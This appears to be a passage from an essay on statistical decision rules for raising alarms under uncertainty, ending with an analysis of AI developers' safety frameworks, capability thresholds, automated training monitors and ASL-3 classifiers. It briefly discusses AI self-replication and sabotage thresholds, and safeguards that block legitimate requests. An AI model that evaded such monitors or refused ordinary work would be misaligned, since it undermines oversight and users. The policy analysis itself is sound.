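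Sunstein repeats an example by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B either $50 or a slap on the wrist. B seems the better choice if you have no idea how likely each outcome is, but A might be better if you were almost certain to receive the $100. A Lawfare article argues that regulators should use maximin for AI because its costs and benefits are uncertain and catastrophe is a real possibility.

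Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gave three reasons to take precautions against worst cases. People sometimes underestimate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and help only later, and some risks have no known probability. The first two are reasons to apply the expected-cost rule properly, and only the third suggests using a different rule.

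Maximin is most convincing under three conditions that Sunstein takes from the philosopher John Rawls: the probabilities are unknown, the chooser cares little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and the rejected options could end in something unacceptable. The second condition is doubtful for AI. If the technology might cure many diseases, a false alarm that delays it could be very costly. Sunstein warns against maximin when avoiding the worst case would impose large costs, remove the chance of a "miracle" or create new uncertain risks. *Paralyzing Principle* argues more broadly that every option carries some risk, so a rule against all risks would forbid everything, including doing nothing.

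Gardiner also requires the worst case to be realistic, which excludes purely imaginary threats. A warner still faces the original question, because someone has to decide how much evidence makes a threat realistic.

### Minimax when the base rate is unknown

Statisticians usually calculate minimax by assigning costs only to errors. Suppose a miss costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. The office's average cost is then 100 times its miss rate when the danger is under way, and equal to its false-alarm rate when there is no danger. Moving the criterion lowers one of these costs and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal.

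For the office, that happens at a score of −0.47. With that criterion, the office misses 0.68% of dangers and raises false alarms in 68% of noise quarters, so its average cost is 0.68 units whatever the base rate. In an example with three coin flips, Brown marks the minimax choice on the same curve as the Neyman–Pearson and expected-cost choices. If both errors are equally bad, minimax makes each error rate about 30%.

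The minimax criterion is the one the office would choose under the expected-cost rule if it believed the danger had a 16% chance each quarter, which is the least favourable base rate. If the base rate is actually 2%, the expected cost is 0.68 units a quarter instead of the minimum of 0.43. If it is 0.02%, the expected cost is about 37 times the minimum.

Another common suggestion is to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely. With R at 100, the office would then raise false alarms in 90% of noise quarters. Sunstein considers the assumption of equal likelihood arbitrary, since by hypothesis nobody has a reason to prefer it to any other.

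Losses that no decision can prevent can also distort minimax. In the earlier dollar example, a correct warning still cost $40 million and a false alarm only $10 million. Every signal quarter was therefore worse than any noise quarter, and an office that minimised its worst total cost would warn every quarter.

*Minimax regret* corrects this by subtracting the cost of the best possible response in each case. A miss then has a regret of $100 million, a false alarm $10 million, and a correct decision zero. The office would set its criterion at 0.25 and raise false alarms in 40% of noise quarters, still far above the 3.6% that the expected-cost rule gives for this R and a 2% base rate.

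Both rules become less extreme if the office can limit the base rate to a range. Suppose R is 100 and the base rate is between 0.2% and 2%. To minimise the highest average cost in that range, the office should plan for 2% and accept a false-alarm rate of 26%. Regret is the difference between a policy's average cost and the lowest possible average cost at the same base rate. The largest regret in the range is smallest at a false-alarm rate of about 14%, which lies between the best rates for the two ends of the range, 3.6% and 26%.

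The office can treat a disputed R the same way. With a base rate of 2% and R between 10 and 1,000, minimising the largest regret gives a false-alarm rate of about 43%. But someone must still choose the range, and its upper limit has a large effect on that rate.

### The Hodges–Lehmann compromise

A warner may have a rough idea of the base rate but not want to rely on it completely. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed minimising average cost under a guessed base rate, but only among policies whose worst-case cost exceeds the minimax cost by no more than a small amount chosen by the warner.

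Suppose the office guesses a base rate of 2% and uses an R of 100. Its worst case is a quarter in which the danger is certainly under way.

| Highest average cost allowed in the worst case | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Average cost if the guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 (minimax) | 0.68% | 68% | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1% | 63% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5% | 36% | 0.45 |
| No limit | 8.7% | 26% | 0.43 |

Limiting the worst case to 5 units, down from 8.7, raises the average cost by only about 6%. The percentage increase is much larger if the office's guess is lower. With a guess of 0.2%, the same limit triples the average cost, from 0.12 to 0.37.

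In this example the limit works as a miss cap, because a worst case of 5 units at an R of 100 means missing at most 5% of dangers. Setting a limit is therefore a way to derive a miss cap from costs instead of choosing a round number. The cap depends strongly on R. If R were 1,000, the same limit would allow only 0.5% misses, and the false-alarm rate would be 72%.

Every rule in the next table except the false-alarm cap requires a cost ratio, or limits on one, and some knowledge of how the indicator would behave during a catastrophe.

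| Rule | Base rate | Cost ratio R | Scores under signal | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm cap | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed with one indicator | The cap |
| Break-even analysis | Needed | Only whether it exceeds one value | Needed | None |
| Expected-cost rule | Needed | Needed | Needed | None |
| Minimax, errors only | Not needed | Needed | Needed | None |
| Minimax regret over a range | Only its limits | Needed, or its limits | Needed | None |
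| Hodges–Lehmann | A guess | Needed | Needed | Limit on the worst case |

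## Who should set the criterion when others pay for false alarms?

Every rule for handling an unknown loss requires someone to choose a number, such as a cap on an error rate, a range for the cost ratio or a limit on the worst case. Whoever chooses it usually bears only part of the loss from each error, and seldom the same share for misses as for false alarms.

### Private cost ratios

Suppose a false alarm costs society one unit and a correct warning saves it ten, so that society's R is 10. A warner who considers only their own losses will use a different ratio:

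private R = society's R × (warner's share of the avertable loss) / (warner's share of the false-alarm cost)

An agency head who takes the full blame for every miss, but bears 1% of the cost of false alarms, acts as if R were 1,000. A developer that would bear the full cost of an alarm about its own product, but only 1% of the harm from a miss, acts as if R were 0.1. With the office's usual indicator and a 2% base rate, they would do this:

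| Who sets the criterion | R they act on | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Cost to society per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who bears equal shares of both errors | 10 | 3.6% | 58% | 0.12 |
| Agency head | 1,000 | 69% | 99.4% | 0.68 |
| Agency head under a 5% false-alarm cap | 1,000 | 5% | 64% | 0.12 |
| Developer | 0.1 | 0.002% | 2% | 0.20 |
| Nobody (no warnings) | – | 0% | 0% | 0.20 |

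The agency head's warnings cost society more than three times as much as having no warnings at all. A 5% cap on the false-alarm rate removes almost all of that excess. The cap does not affect the developer, whose rate is already far below 5%.

A cap on misses would make the developer warn more often, but it has to be loose. If the developer could miss at most 40% of dangers, the cost to society would fall to 0.12. If it could miss at most 5%, it would raise false alarms in 36% of noise quarters, and the cost would rise to 0.36. When nobody knows whether a warner tends to warn too often or too rarely, loose caps on both false alarms and misses can be safer than a single cap. Limiting false alarms to 10% and misses to 25% keeps the cost between 0.14 and 0.15, whatever the warner's private R.

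The first row of the table also applies to a warner who bears only 1% of society's loss from each error, because the private R is still 10 and the warner still chooses society's criterion. An official whom the public criticises mildly, but in proportion to the loss from each error, would therefore choose a better criterion for society than one who faces ruin for a miss.

Whoever sets the cap still needs a rough idea of society's R. Suppose the agency head always exaggerates R by a factor of 100. If society's true R is above about 120, a 5% cap leaves society worse off than letting the agency head overwarn.

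### Tests that deter bad proposals

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, gives a different reason to fix an error rate in advance, which is that it can keep people with bad proposals from applying. The main example is a company that wants a regulator to approve a drug. The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a test and commits to approving any drug that passes.
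2. The company learns whether its drug is good or harmful. The regulator can't observe this.
3. The company decides whether to pay c for a trial. It can't recover the money if the drug fails.
4. If the drug passes, the company earns b, even if the drug is harmful.

A trial is worth running only if the chance of passing exceeds c/b, the trial cost divided by the company's gain from approval. A harmful drug passes with a probability of at most α, the test level, so if α is no higher than c/b, no company gains by testing a drug it knows to be harmful. A good drug is more likely to pass, so its maker can still profit from a trial. The best level is therefore c/b, because lowering α further would reject more good drugs without deterring any more harmful ones.

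For example, suppose a trial costs $120 million and approval is worth $800 million, so that c/b is 15%. At a test level of 10%, the maker of a harmful drug would spend $120 million for an expected return of $80 million. At 20%, the expected return would be $160 million, and the trial would be worth running. Repeating the trial until it succeeds doesn't help the company, because it pays the full cost each time.

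These are close to the real figures. In *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, a set of slides on the model, Tetenov (2017) puts the average cost of Phase III trials, the last stage before approval, at $119.2 million. For the gain from approval, the calculation uses the average research and development spending per approved drug, $802 million, because an earlier analysis found average profits to be about the same. Dividing the cost by the gain gives a level of 14.9%. Drugs in the top tenth earn 5.5 times as much in sales, which lowers the level to 2.7% if their trials cost the same. A single level for all drugs would therefore be too lenient for the most profitable ones and stricter than necessary for the rest.

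The commitment in step 1 is essential. If the deterrent works, every drug that reaches a trial is good. A regulator who then applied the expected-cost rule to those drugs would approve even the ones that failed, and companies would soon start testing harmful drugs. The test is meant to influence which drugs companies submit, so the regulator has to follow it even when it seems to give the wrong answer about a particular drug.

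Tetenov's draft *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014) compares this with a regulator who plans for the worst case and assumes that companies don't respond to the test. That regulator would approve nothing, since any usable test lets some harmful drugs through. If companies do respond, a level of c/b also keeps out all harmful drugs, and good ones can still pass. If they don't, a 5% level is hard to justify. Under one standard worst-case argument, it is justified only if wrongful approvals are 19 times as bad as wrongful rejections. Under another, which takes account of how harmful or beneficial the drug is, they must be 102 times as bad.

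A regulator who knew the base rate of harmful drugs among all the drugs companies might submit would choose a slightly more lenient level than c/b. This would let through a few mildly harmful drugs, but also more good ones. The difference disappears as harmful candidates come to outnumber good ones. In practice nobody can observe that base rate, because the existing test already keeps companies from submitting many harmful drugs.

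### When proponents are unsure

The simplest version of the model assumes that companies know whether their drugs work. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, assume instead that each company has only a private estimate. By paying for a trial, it reveals that it has some confidence in the drug. For a company that cares only about average profit, this limits the false share of approvals, meaning the share of approved drugs that don't work:

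false share ≤ [α / (1 − α)] × [(b − c) / c]

If c/b is 15%, the limit on the false share is 6% at a test level of 1% and 30% at a level of 5%. At Tetenov's level of 15%, the limit is 100%, so the formula gives no protection. A regulator who thought approving a bad drug was four times as bad as approving a good one was good would need a false share of at most 20%, which a test level of 3.4% guarantees. The regulator therefore needs a cost ratio again once companies are unsure.

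Shi and colleagues also apply a version of this limit to American drug approvals, assuming a trial costs $200 million. One simplified protocol approves a drug if either of two trials gives a p-value below 5%. The limit on the false share is then 20% for a drug that would earn $1 billion if it worked, and 94% for one that would earn $50 billion. Companies that dislike risk need more confidence before they run a trial, which lowers the limit.

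Very large potential profits cause problems in Tetenov's model too. In one example, a company thinks its product is 90% likely to be harmful and 10% likely to be very good. The company would earn nothing if the product is harmful and ten units if it is very good, and a trial costs half a unit. At the prescribed level of 50%, the trial is worth 0.34 units to the company on average, although the regulator expects a loss.

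Chen, Hossain and Chen seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025). They let companies choose the size of the trial and count good drugs that never reach the market as errors. They find a critical level below which no company with an inferior drug applies, so any stricter level only loses good drugs. Using rough public data on costs and revenues, they estimate that the critical level is close to 5% for drugs with median revenue. For a cancer drug that would earn about $5 billion, it is between 10% and 20%, so a 5% rule may keep effective but less profitable drugs off the market.

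The two results differ because Chen and colleagues assume that companies know how effective their drugs are, while Shi and colleagues assume that they don't. For a new kind of technology, it is safer to assume that companies don't know how well it works, and that assumption favours a stricter level.

Regulators can also vary the terms of the test. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) shows how a menu of tests can make companies reveal their private estimates. Suppose approval is worth $100 million and the evidence has a separation of 2. The regulator offers a 5% test for $30 million and a 1% test for $10 million. Companies that think their product has less than about a 29% chance of being ineffective will choose the 5% test. Those that put the chance between 29% and 75% will choose the 1% test, and the rest will choose neither.

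Other work covers companies that can test several claims or keep collecting data. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021) set the level for each claim by dividing the total research cost by the total possible gain. The level can stay the same if testing a second claim costs as much as testing the first, but must halve if the second test costs nothing. Using data on clinical trials, they find that a level of 5% for one claim should fall to 3.2% for each of two.

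*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) uses e-values that are updated as data arrive. A worthless product's e-value has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 and a 1-in-100 chance of ever reaching 100. If entry costs $10 million, the regulator could offer a reward of $100 million when the e-value reaches 20 and another $500 million when it reaches 100. A worthless product would earn at most $5 million on average from each reward, or $10 million in total, so its maker couldn't expect a profit no matter when it chose to stop.

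Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, apply the approach to AI providers who pay a fee to enter a market and earn more if their test results are good. They prove that such a scheme can deter every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant (and a technical condition holds). Checklists often fail to meet this condition. Suppose a system may make errors for at most 10% of people in each of two groups. One system has error rates of 2% and 16%, and another has 16% and 2%. Both fail, but a provider who switches between them at random, using each half the time, has an error rate of 9% in each group and passes. A scheme that made both systems unprofitable would also turn away a compliant provider with the same error rates as the mixture.

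### From approvals to warnings

In Tetenov's model, the capped error is approving something harmful. If the proponent is a developer who wants to release a system, that error is a miss, so the model supports capping misses. Suppose safety tests cost $10 million and release is worth $1 billion. To deter a developer who knows its system is dangerous, the tests must pass at most 1% of dangerous systems. With the office's indicator, tests that strict would also fail 63% of safe systems. A developer with a safe system would still apply, because a 37% chance of $1 billion is worth far more than $10 million.

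The model supports a false-alarm cap only when the proponent wants an alarm. The proponent could be a company that sells protective equipment, or an agency whose budget grows after each alarm. The cap should then equal the cost of gathering the evidence divided by the proponent's gain from the alarm. If a study costs $1 million and an alarm would bring in $10 million, the cap is 10%. If the study costs only $10,000, the cap is 0.1% even when the danger is serious, and the office's indicator would catch only 14% of real dangers.

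The result holds only if the proponent knows more about the danger than the body that sets the rule does, and pays for the evidence before seeing it. The body must know what the evidence costs and what the proponent could gain, be able to verify the evidence, and commit to ignoring any that falls short. That last condition is hard to meet when the evidence points to a catastrophe. A regulator can reject a promising drug and wait for another trial, but a government that ignores a score just below its criterion may not be able to act later.

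Tetenov also assumes that the regulator's payoff from a rejection is zero. This is reasonable for a useless drug, though rejecting a good drug leaves patients without it. Rejecting a warning can mean that the catastrophe happens, and a worst-case planner who counted that loss would have no reason to focus on false alarms.

A public office that monitors an indicator on a fixed budget doesn't fit the model well. It pays almost nothing extra to propose an alarm, and its bias comes mainly from blame. A cap may still be useful because the office's private R is distorted, but c/b doesn't give the right level for that cap.

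### What people may impose on others

An alarm imposes precautions on people who may never have agreed to them, and a false-alarm cap can limit how often this happens. The best argument for such a limit comes from criminal trials, which Neyman and Pearson used as a comparison. Courts don't lower the standard of proof when crime becomes more common, even if doing so would reduce total harm. An innocent defendant can object that the state shouldn't punish them to protect other people.

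A 5% cap offers a similar guarantee to anyone whose life a false alarm would disrupt. In a quiet quarter, the chance of that disruption is at most 5%, whatever the office believes about the base rate or the size of the loss. The expected-cost rule offers no such guarantee. If the office revised R from 10 to 10,000, its false-alarm rate would rise from 3.6% to 95%, and the people affected would have no say in the revision.

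But the people a miss would harm didn't consent either. Tightening the office's cap on the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises its miss rate from 36% to 63%. Any criterion, including never warning, exposes someone to an error they didn't choose.

A defender of the cap on false alarms could reply that the warner causes the harm from a false alarm, while something else causes the catastrophe. This reply is somewhat persuasive for a flood, but less so when identifiable people create the danger for profit, because they are already imposing a risk on others without consent. They have less right to complain when a false alarm interrupts their work than a patient has when it delays a medicine they are waiting for.

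The case for a cap is also weak when the same people bear both errors. Suppose everyone living below a dam would bear the burden of needless evacuations and suffer in a flood, and each of them thinks a timely warning is worth 100 needless evacuations. Given the office's indicator and base rate, they would all choose a false-alarm rate of 26%. A 5% cap imposed in the name of consent would override that choice. The cap protects people from being used for others' benefit only where some bear the burden of false alarms and others receive the protection.

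The objection to paying for other people's safety depends on how much each person pays as well as how often. If an alarm costs each person $100, a 5% false-alarm rate costs them an average of $5 per noise quarter. If it costs $3,400, as in the earlier example of Covid-scale restrictions, keeping the average at $5 would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.15%, and the office would catch only one danger in six. A limit based on consent should therefore allow more false alarms for a request to inspect something than for an order to shut it down.

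Neither the people burdened by false alarms nor those the warnings protect can fairly set the criterion alone. A legislature or council that answers to both groups is a better choice, with the warner applying the limit it sets. A fixed cap on the false-alarm rate has a practical advantage because voters can understand it and the warner can't quietly change it by revising the base rate. Voting is still a poor substitute for consent when the danger also threatens foreigners or people not yet born.

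### Publishing a probability instead

A warner could avoid choosing a criterion by publishing the probability of danger and letting everyone decide for themselves. Philosophers of science have debated a similar proposal as a reply to Rudner's argument from *inductive risk*, which holds that the evidence scientists require should depend on how serious a mistake would be. According to Kaivanto and Steel, Heather Douglas later argued that scientists have a moral duty to consider the harm their mistaken claims could do.

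In 1956 Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They could report how probable each hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. Isaac Levi thought that scientists do accept hypotheses, but should do so using only scientific values such as simplicity and explanatory power.

Jeffrey's proposal works well when each recipient can respond separately. Suppose half the public has an R of 10, the other half has an R of 1,000, and a false alarm costs everyone the same. With a single alarm based on the average R of 505, the average cost is about 0.71 units a quarter. If everyone sees the probability and applies their own criterion, the average cost falls to 0.46. Most of the gain goes to people with an R of 10, who no longer have to respond to alarms in 57% of noise quarters.

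But reporting a probability doesn't remove every value judgement. Douglas pointed out that scientists also face inductive risk while producing the evidence, such as when they decide whether a borderline tissue sample shows a malignant tumour, or whether to assume that a chemical is harmless below some dose. A warner with a distorted private R could make these choices in a way that raises or lowers the published probability. Weather forecasters who did this would soon be found out, because rain would come more or less often than they predicted, but nobody could check a probability for a single catastrophe that way.

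The bigger problem is that many responses have to be collective. A city either closes its only bridge or keeps it open, even if residents want different thresholds. Publishing a probability then passes the choice of criterion from the warner to whoever controls the bridge. That may be an improvement if the controller answers to the public, but someone still has to set one threshold for everybody.

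If nobody has that authority, the result depends on how many people must act to prevent the harm. Suppose ten factories discharge waste into a river, and the water stays safe only if all ten stop. The warner publishes a 10% probability of serious harm. Nine owners would stop at 5%, but the tenth only at 30%. If the nine stop, they lose production and prevent nothing. Their R is therefore zero, and once they realise this, they have no reason to stop either. The least cautious owner has in effect set the criterion for the whole river. Competing AI developers could end up in a similar position.

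The opposite happens when any one recipient can impose the response on everyone. If ten agencies can each close an airport, the one with the highest R sets the criterion. The problem is worse if the agencies use independent indicators. Even if each agency capped its false-alarm rate at 5%, at least one would raise a false alarm in 40% of noise quarters.

Publishing the probability is still useful when the response is collective. Outsiders can use it to challenge the threshold, and people can take private precautions before the authorities act.

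### Paying for false alarms

People who pay for false alarms have much less reason to object if the people the warnings protect compensate them. Suppose, as before, that a hit saves $100 million and a false alarm costs $10 million. Over 1,000 quarters, an office with a 5% cap would save about $1.28 billion and cause $490 million in false-alarm costs. The people it protects could pay all these costs, about $2 million a year, and still be $790 million better off.

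By the same calculation, a criterion is too lenient if its false-alarm rate exceeds about 17%, because the warnings then save less than the compensation costs. The agency head who warned in 69% of noise quarters would save almost $2 billion over the period and owe $6.8 billion in compensation.

Who pays also affects the criterion. If the agency head who takes all the blame for misses also had to bear the full cost of false alarms, their private R would fall from 1,000 to 10, which is society's value. But an office that bears only 1% of the cost of both errors already chooses the right criterion. If it had to pay full compensation for false alarms from its own budget, its private R would fall to 0.1 and it would almost stop warning. In that case, a separate fund should pay the compensation, or the office should receive matching credit for its hits.

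A scheme that compensates people only for false alarms would have to decide which alarms were false, which is difficult because a warning that prevents a disaster can look exactly like one that was never needed. Paying for the precautions after every alarm would avoid that decision, but at the 5% cap it would mean paying for about 62 alarms instead of 49. People who expect payment may also be more willing to respond to the next warning, which would reduce the problem of the villagers who stopped coming. But they might also inflate their claims or take needlessly expensive precautions, so the fund would need fixed rates or audits.

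Money can replace a week's wages, but it can't compensate a patient who dies because a false alarm delayed a treatment. A missed catastrophe could kill both the people owed compensation and those who should have paid it. Consent therefore gives little reason for a strict cap on false alarms when most of the harm they cause is financial and the fund actually pays. The objection based on consent remains when the harm includes deaths, or when the government promises compensation and never pays it.

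## Which rule do AI safety frameworks follow?

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out what evidence about a model will lead them to add safeguards, hold back a release or stop training. Such a finding is an alarm that the developer raises about its own product. The model counts as signal if it would be dangerous without the extra precautions, and as noise if it wouldn't.

Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, which evaluates AI models, lists what such frameworks share, including a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready.

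Anthropic and OpenAI mainly try to limit misses. But neither company's framework contains a tolerated miss rate, a base rate or a cost ratio, so outsiders can't tell how cautious its warning criterion is.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A *capability threshold* describes something a model can do. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. A *risk threshold* is a limit on how severe and how likely harm may be.

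Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) gave the first full account of how risk thresholds differ from capability thresholds, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a few percentage points. They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

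Suppose five groups a year would use a model to attempt a catastrophic cyberattack. Each attempt would have a 1% chance of success with the model's help, and safeguards would block nine attempts in ten. The chance of a successful attack is then about 0.5% a year, compared with 4.9% without safeguards. A company that limits this risk to 1% a year could release the model only with the safeguards. If 20 groups would try instead of five, the risk would be about 2% even with safeguards, and the company would have to strengthen them or withhold the model, even though the model would be no more capable.

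In January 2026, researchers proposed setting thresholds for cyber risk with *Bayesian networks*, diagrams of linked events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. The calculation above is a very small example of one. If tests left the company thinking that success rates of 1% and 5% per attempt were equally likely, it would use the average of 3%, and the yearly risk would rise from 0.5% to 1.5%. A network shows which uncertain input pushes the risk over the limit. Someone still has to guess how many groups would try, because tests of the AI model can't measure that.

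A limit on the probability of danger also implies a cost ratio. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that risk is contained, without defining "strong". If it meant at most a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, the cost ratio R would be 99. A company that thought a needless pause would cost $1 billion would be valuing the loss averted by a necessary pause at $99 billion, or about 10,000 lives at $10 million each. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns weapons that could do as much harm as Covid-19. If releasing the model would cause a pandemic that killed a million people, and a pause would prevent it, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.01%.

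Companies rarely publish the figures needed for this check. Stelling and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that companies generally fail to define quantitative risk tolerances, which leaves them with no precise figure to justify. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators were ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. This is consistent with the argument that no one who bears the consequences of only one of the two errors should make that choice.

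### What counts as an alarm

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". In version 3.4, it instead promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. That is closer to the expected-cost rule, though Anthropic does not have to quantify either the benefits or the risks.

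OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, defines two levels of capability. OpenAI won't deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, and a "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. A group of company leaders makes recommendations, which top management can approve or reject. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026. It also maintains the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

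OpenAI added a more immediate alarm that August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors watch models during training and testing. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the flag is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

| Framework | What counts as an alarm | Error it mainly limits | Who pays first for a false alarm |
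|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A model reaches a capability threshold, or Anthropic can't show that it is far enough below | Misses | Anthropic, and users whose harmless requests it blocks |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A model crosses a capability threshold | Misses, weighed against benefits and rivals' conduct | Anthropic and its users |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A model reaches High or Critical capability | Misses | OpenAI, then customers waiting for the model |
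| OpenAI, monitoring rule | Staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority flag is false | Misses | OpenAI |

### A margin below the dangerous level

Developers test models only periodically, and the tests are imprecise. A developer can allow for both problems by acting at an *alert threshold*, Google DeepMind's term for a test result that shows a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests.

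Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 points on some scale. The developer tests every three months, models gain up to 5 points between tests, and test errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. A model whose true level is 95 could reach 100 before the next test, so the developer needs to catch it now. To miss at most 5% of such models, the developer must set the alert 1.645 standard deviations below 95, at about 87. If it tests only every six months, models can gain 10 points between tests, and the alert falls to about 82.

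Anthropic's early policy had a margin of this kind. It aimed for tests that would give warning before a sixfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. In October 2024 the company replaced the fixed margin with a requirement to show that models were "sufficiently far" from the thresholds, because the science of testing couldn't support confident predictions about the margin's size. It also moved from testing every three months to every six, since the shorter interval had encouraged rushed tests. In the example, testing less often would require a lower alert.

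Many false alarms about a rising capability are merely early. In the example, a model line that sets off the alert at 82 would become dangerous about 11 months later if it kept improving at the same pace. The developer would pay for 11 months of unneeded safeguards but would have time to make them work before they mattered. This extra time lowers the cost of a false alarm, which raises R and justifies a more lenient criterion. The argument doesn't apply to a capability that stops improving before it becomes dangerous.

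The early alarm can also lead to a less demanding response. In the same revision, Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt without human help into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would not automatically require stronger safeguards.

### Protections that nobody had shown to be necessary

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and it released every model before May 2025 under the second level. That month it released Claude Opus 4 under the third, ASL-3, without having established that the model needed it. Anthropic explained that its policy required stronger protection for any model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold, and that the policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution". It had ruled out the need for ASL-3 for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but for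 Opus 4 it could rule out only the need for a level stricter than ASL-3.

The first part of ASL-3 was a set of more than 100 security controls protecting the model's weights, the numbers an attacker would have to steal to run the model without safeguards. One control limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, so copying such a large file would take a thief a long time. The second part was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers as they appear and block those that could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The classifiers target long chains of instructions, not single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin.

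Anthropic acknowledged that the new measures might "occasionally affect legitimate queries", but gave no rate. It expected the classifiers to increase its computing costs moderately. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

This was a miss cap, because Anthropic treated the model as dangerous until tests showed otherwise. But Anthropic wrote "sufficiently far" instead of giving a tolerated miss rate. The number matters because a stricter cap can cause many more false alarms. For the office with one indicator, tightening the cap from 5% to 1% raised the false-alarm rate from 36% to 63%. Anthropic also could not have measured its miss rate from past cases, because it had no set of models that it knew to be dangerous in this way.

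The best defence of such a lenient criterion is that the safeguards are designed to be narrow. If a classifier blocked one harmless request in 10,000, a service with 100 million requests a day would block 10,000 of them. This would burden biologists and chemists in particular, who had no say in the decision. But each of them loses far less than a person whose city evacuates for no reason, and Anthropic pays for the security controls.

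Nine months later, Anthropic still couldn't say whether the danger was real, even for newer models, and Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. The company had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

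Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. The ambiguous evidence was enough to justify its own safeguards but was a weak basis for asking others to do the same. These judgments are consistent because rules for a whole industry are far more burdensome than a filter on one company's product, though they might also avert more harm.

A second ambiguous case arose in February 2026, when Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The company therefore did much of what an alarm would have required, although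 it had not declared one.

A developer can also change how often it raises alarms by redefining the danger. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Its reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may just continue. Still, the clarification moves some possible cases from signal to noise, and a published error rate would not show this.

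### When rivals do not pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

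The difficulty of responding to the next alarm helps explain the change, because a miss cap is much easier to keep when an alarm only requires adding a filter. Anthropic had introduced ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but it thought the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Under the old policy, Anthropic might therefore have had to pause indefinitely if it couldn't show that a model was safe, and the evidence was likely to stay ambiguous.

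Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while competitors continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Rivals can change both quantities in the cost ratio, the loss that an alarm averts and the cost of raising it. Suppose there are five similar developers. Each one that pauses needlessly loses 1 unit to delay, and if all five pause in time, they avert a loss of 1,000 units. A developer that pauses alone also loses customers worth 3 units.

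| Who pauses | Loss averted | Cost of a false alarm | R | Pause when the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1,000 | 5 | 200 | 0.5% |
| One, which causes a fifth of the risk, ignoring lost customers | 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| One, which causes a fifth of the risk, counting lost customers | 200 | 4 | 50 | 2% |
| One, when rivals would probably cause the same disaster anyway | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 29% |

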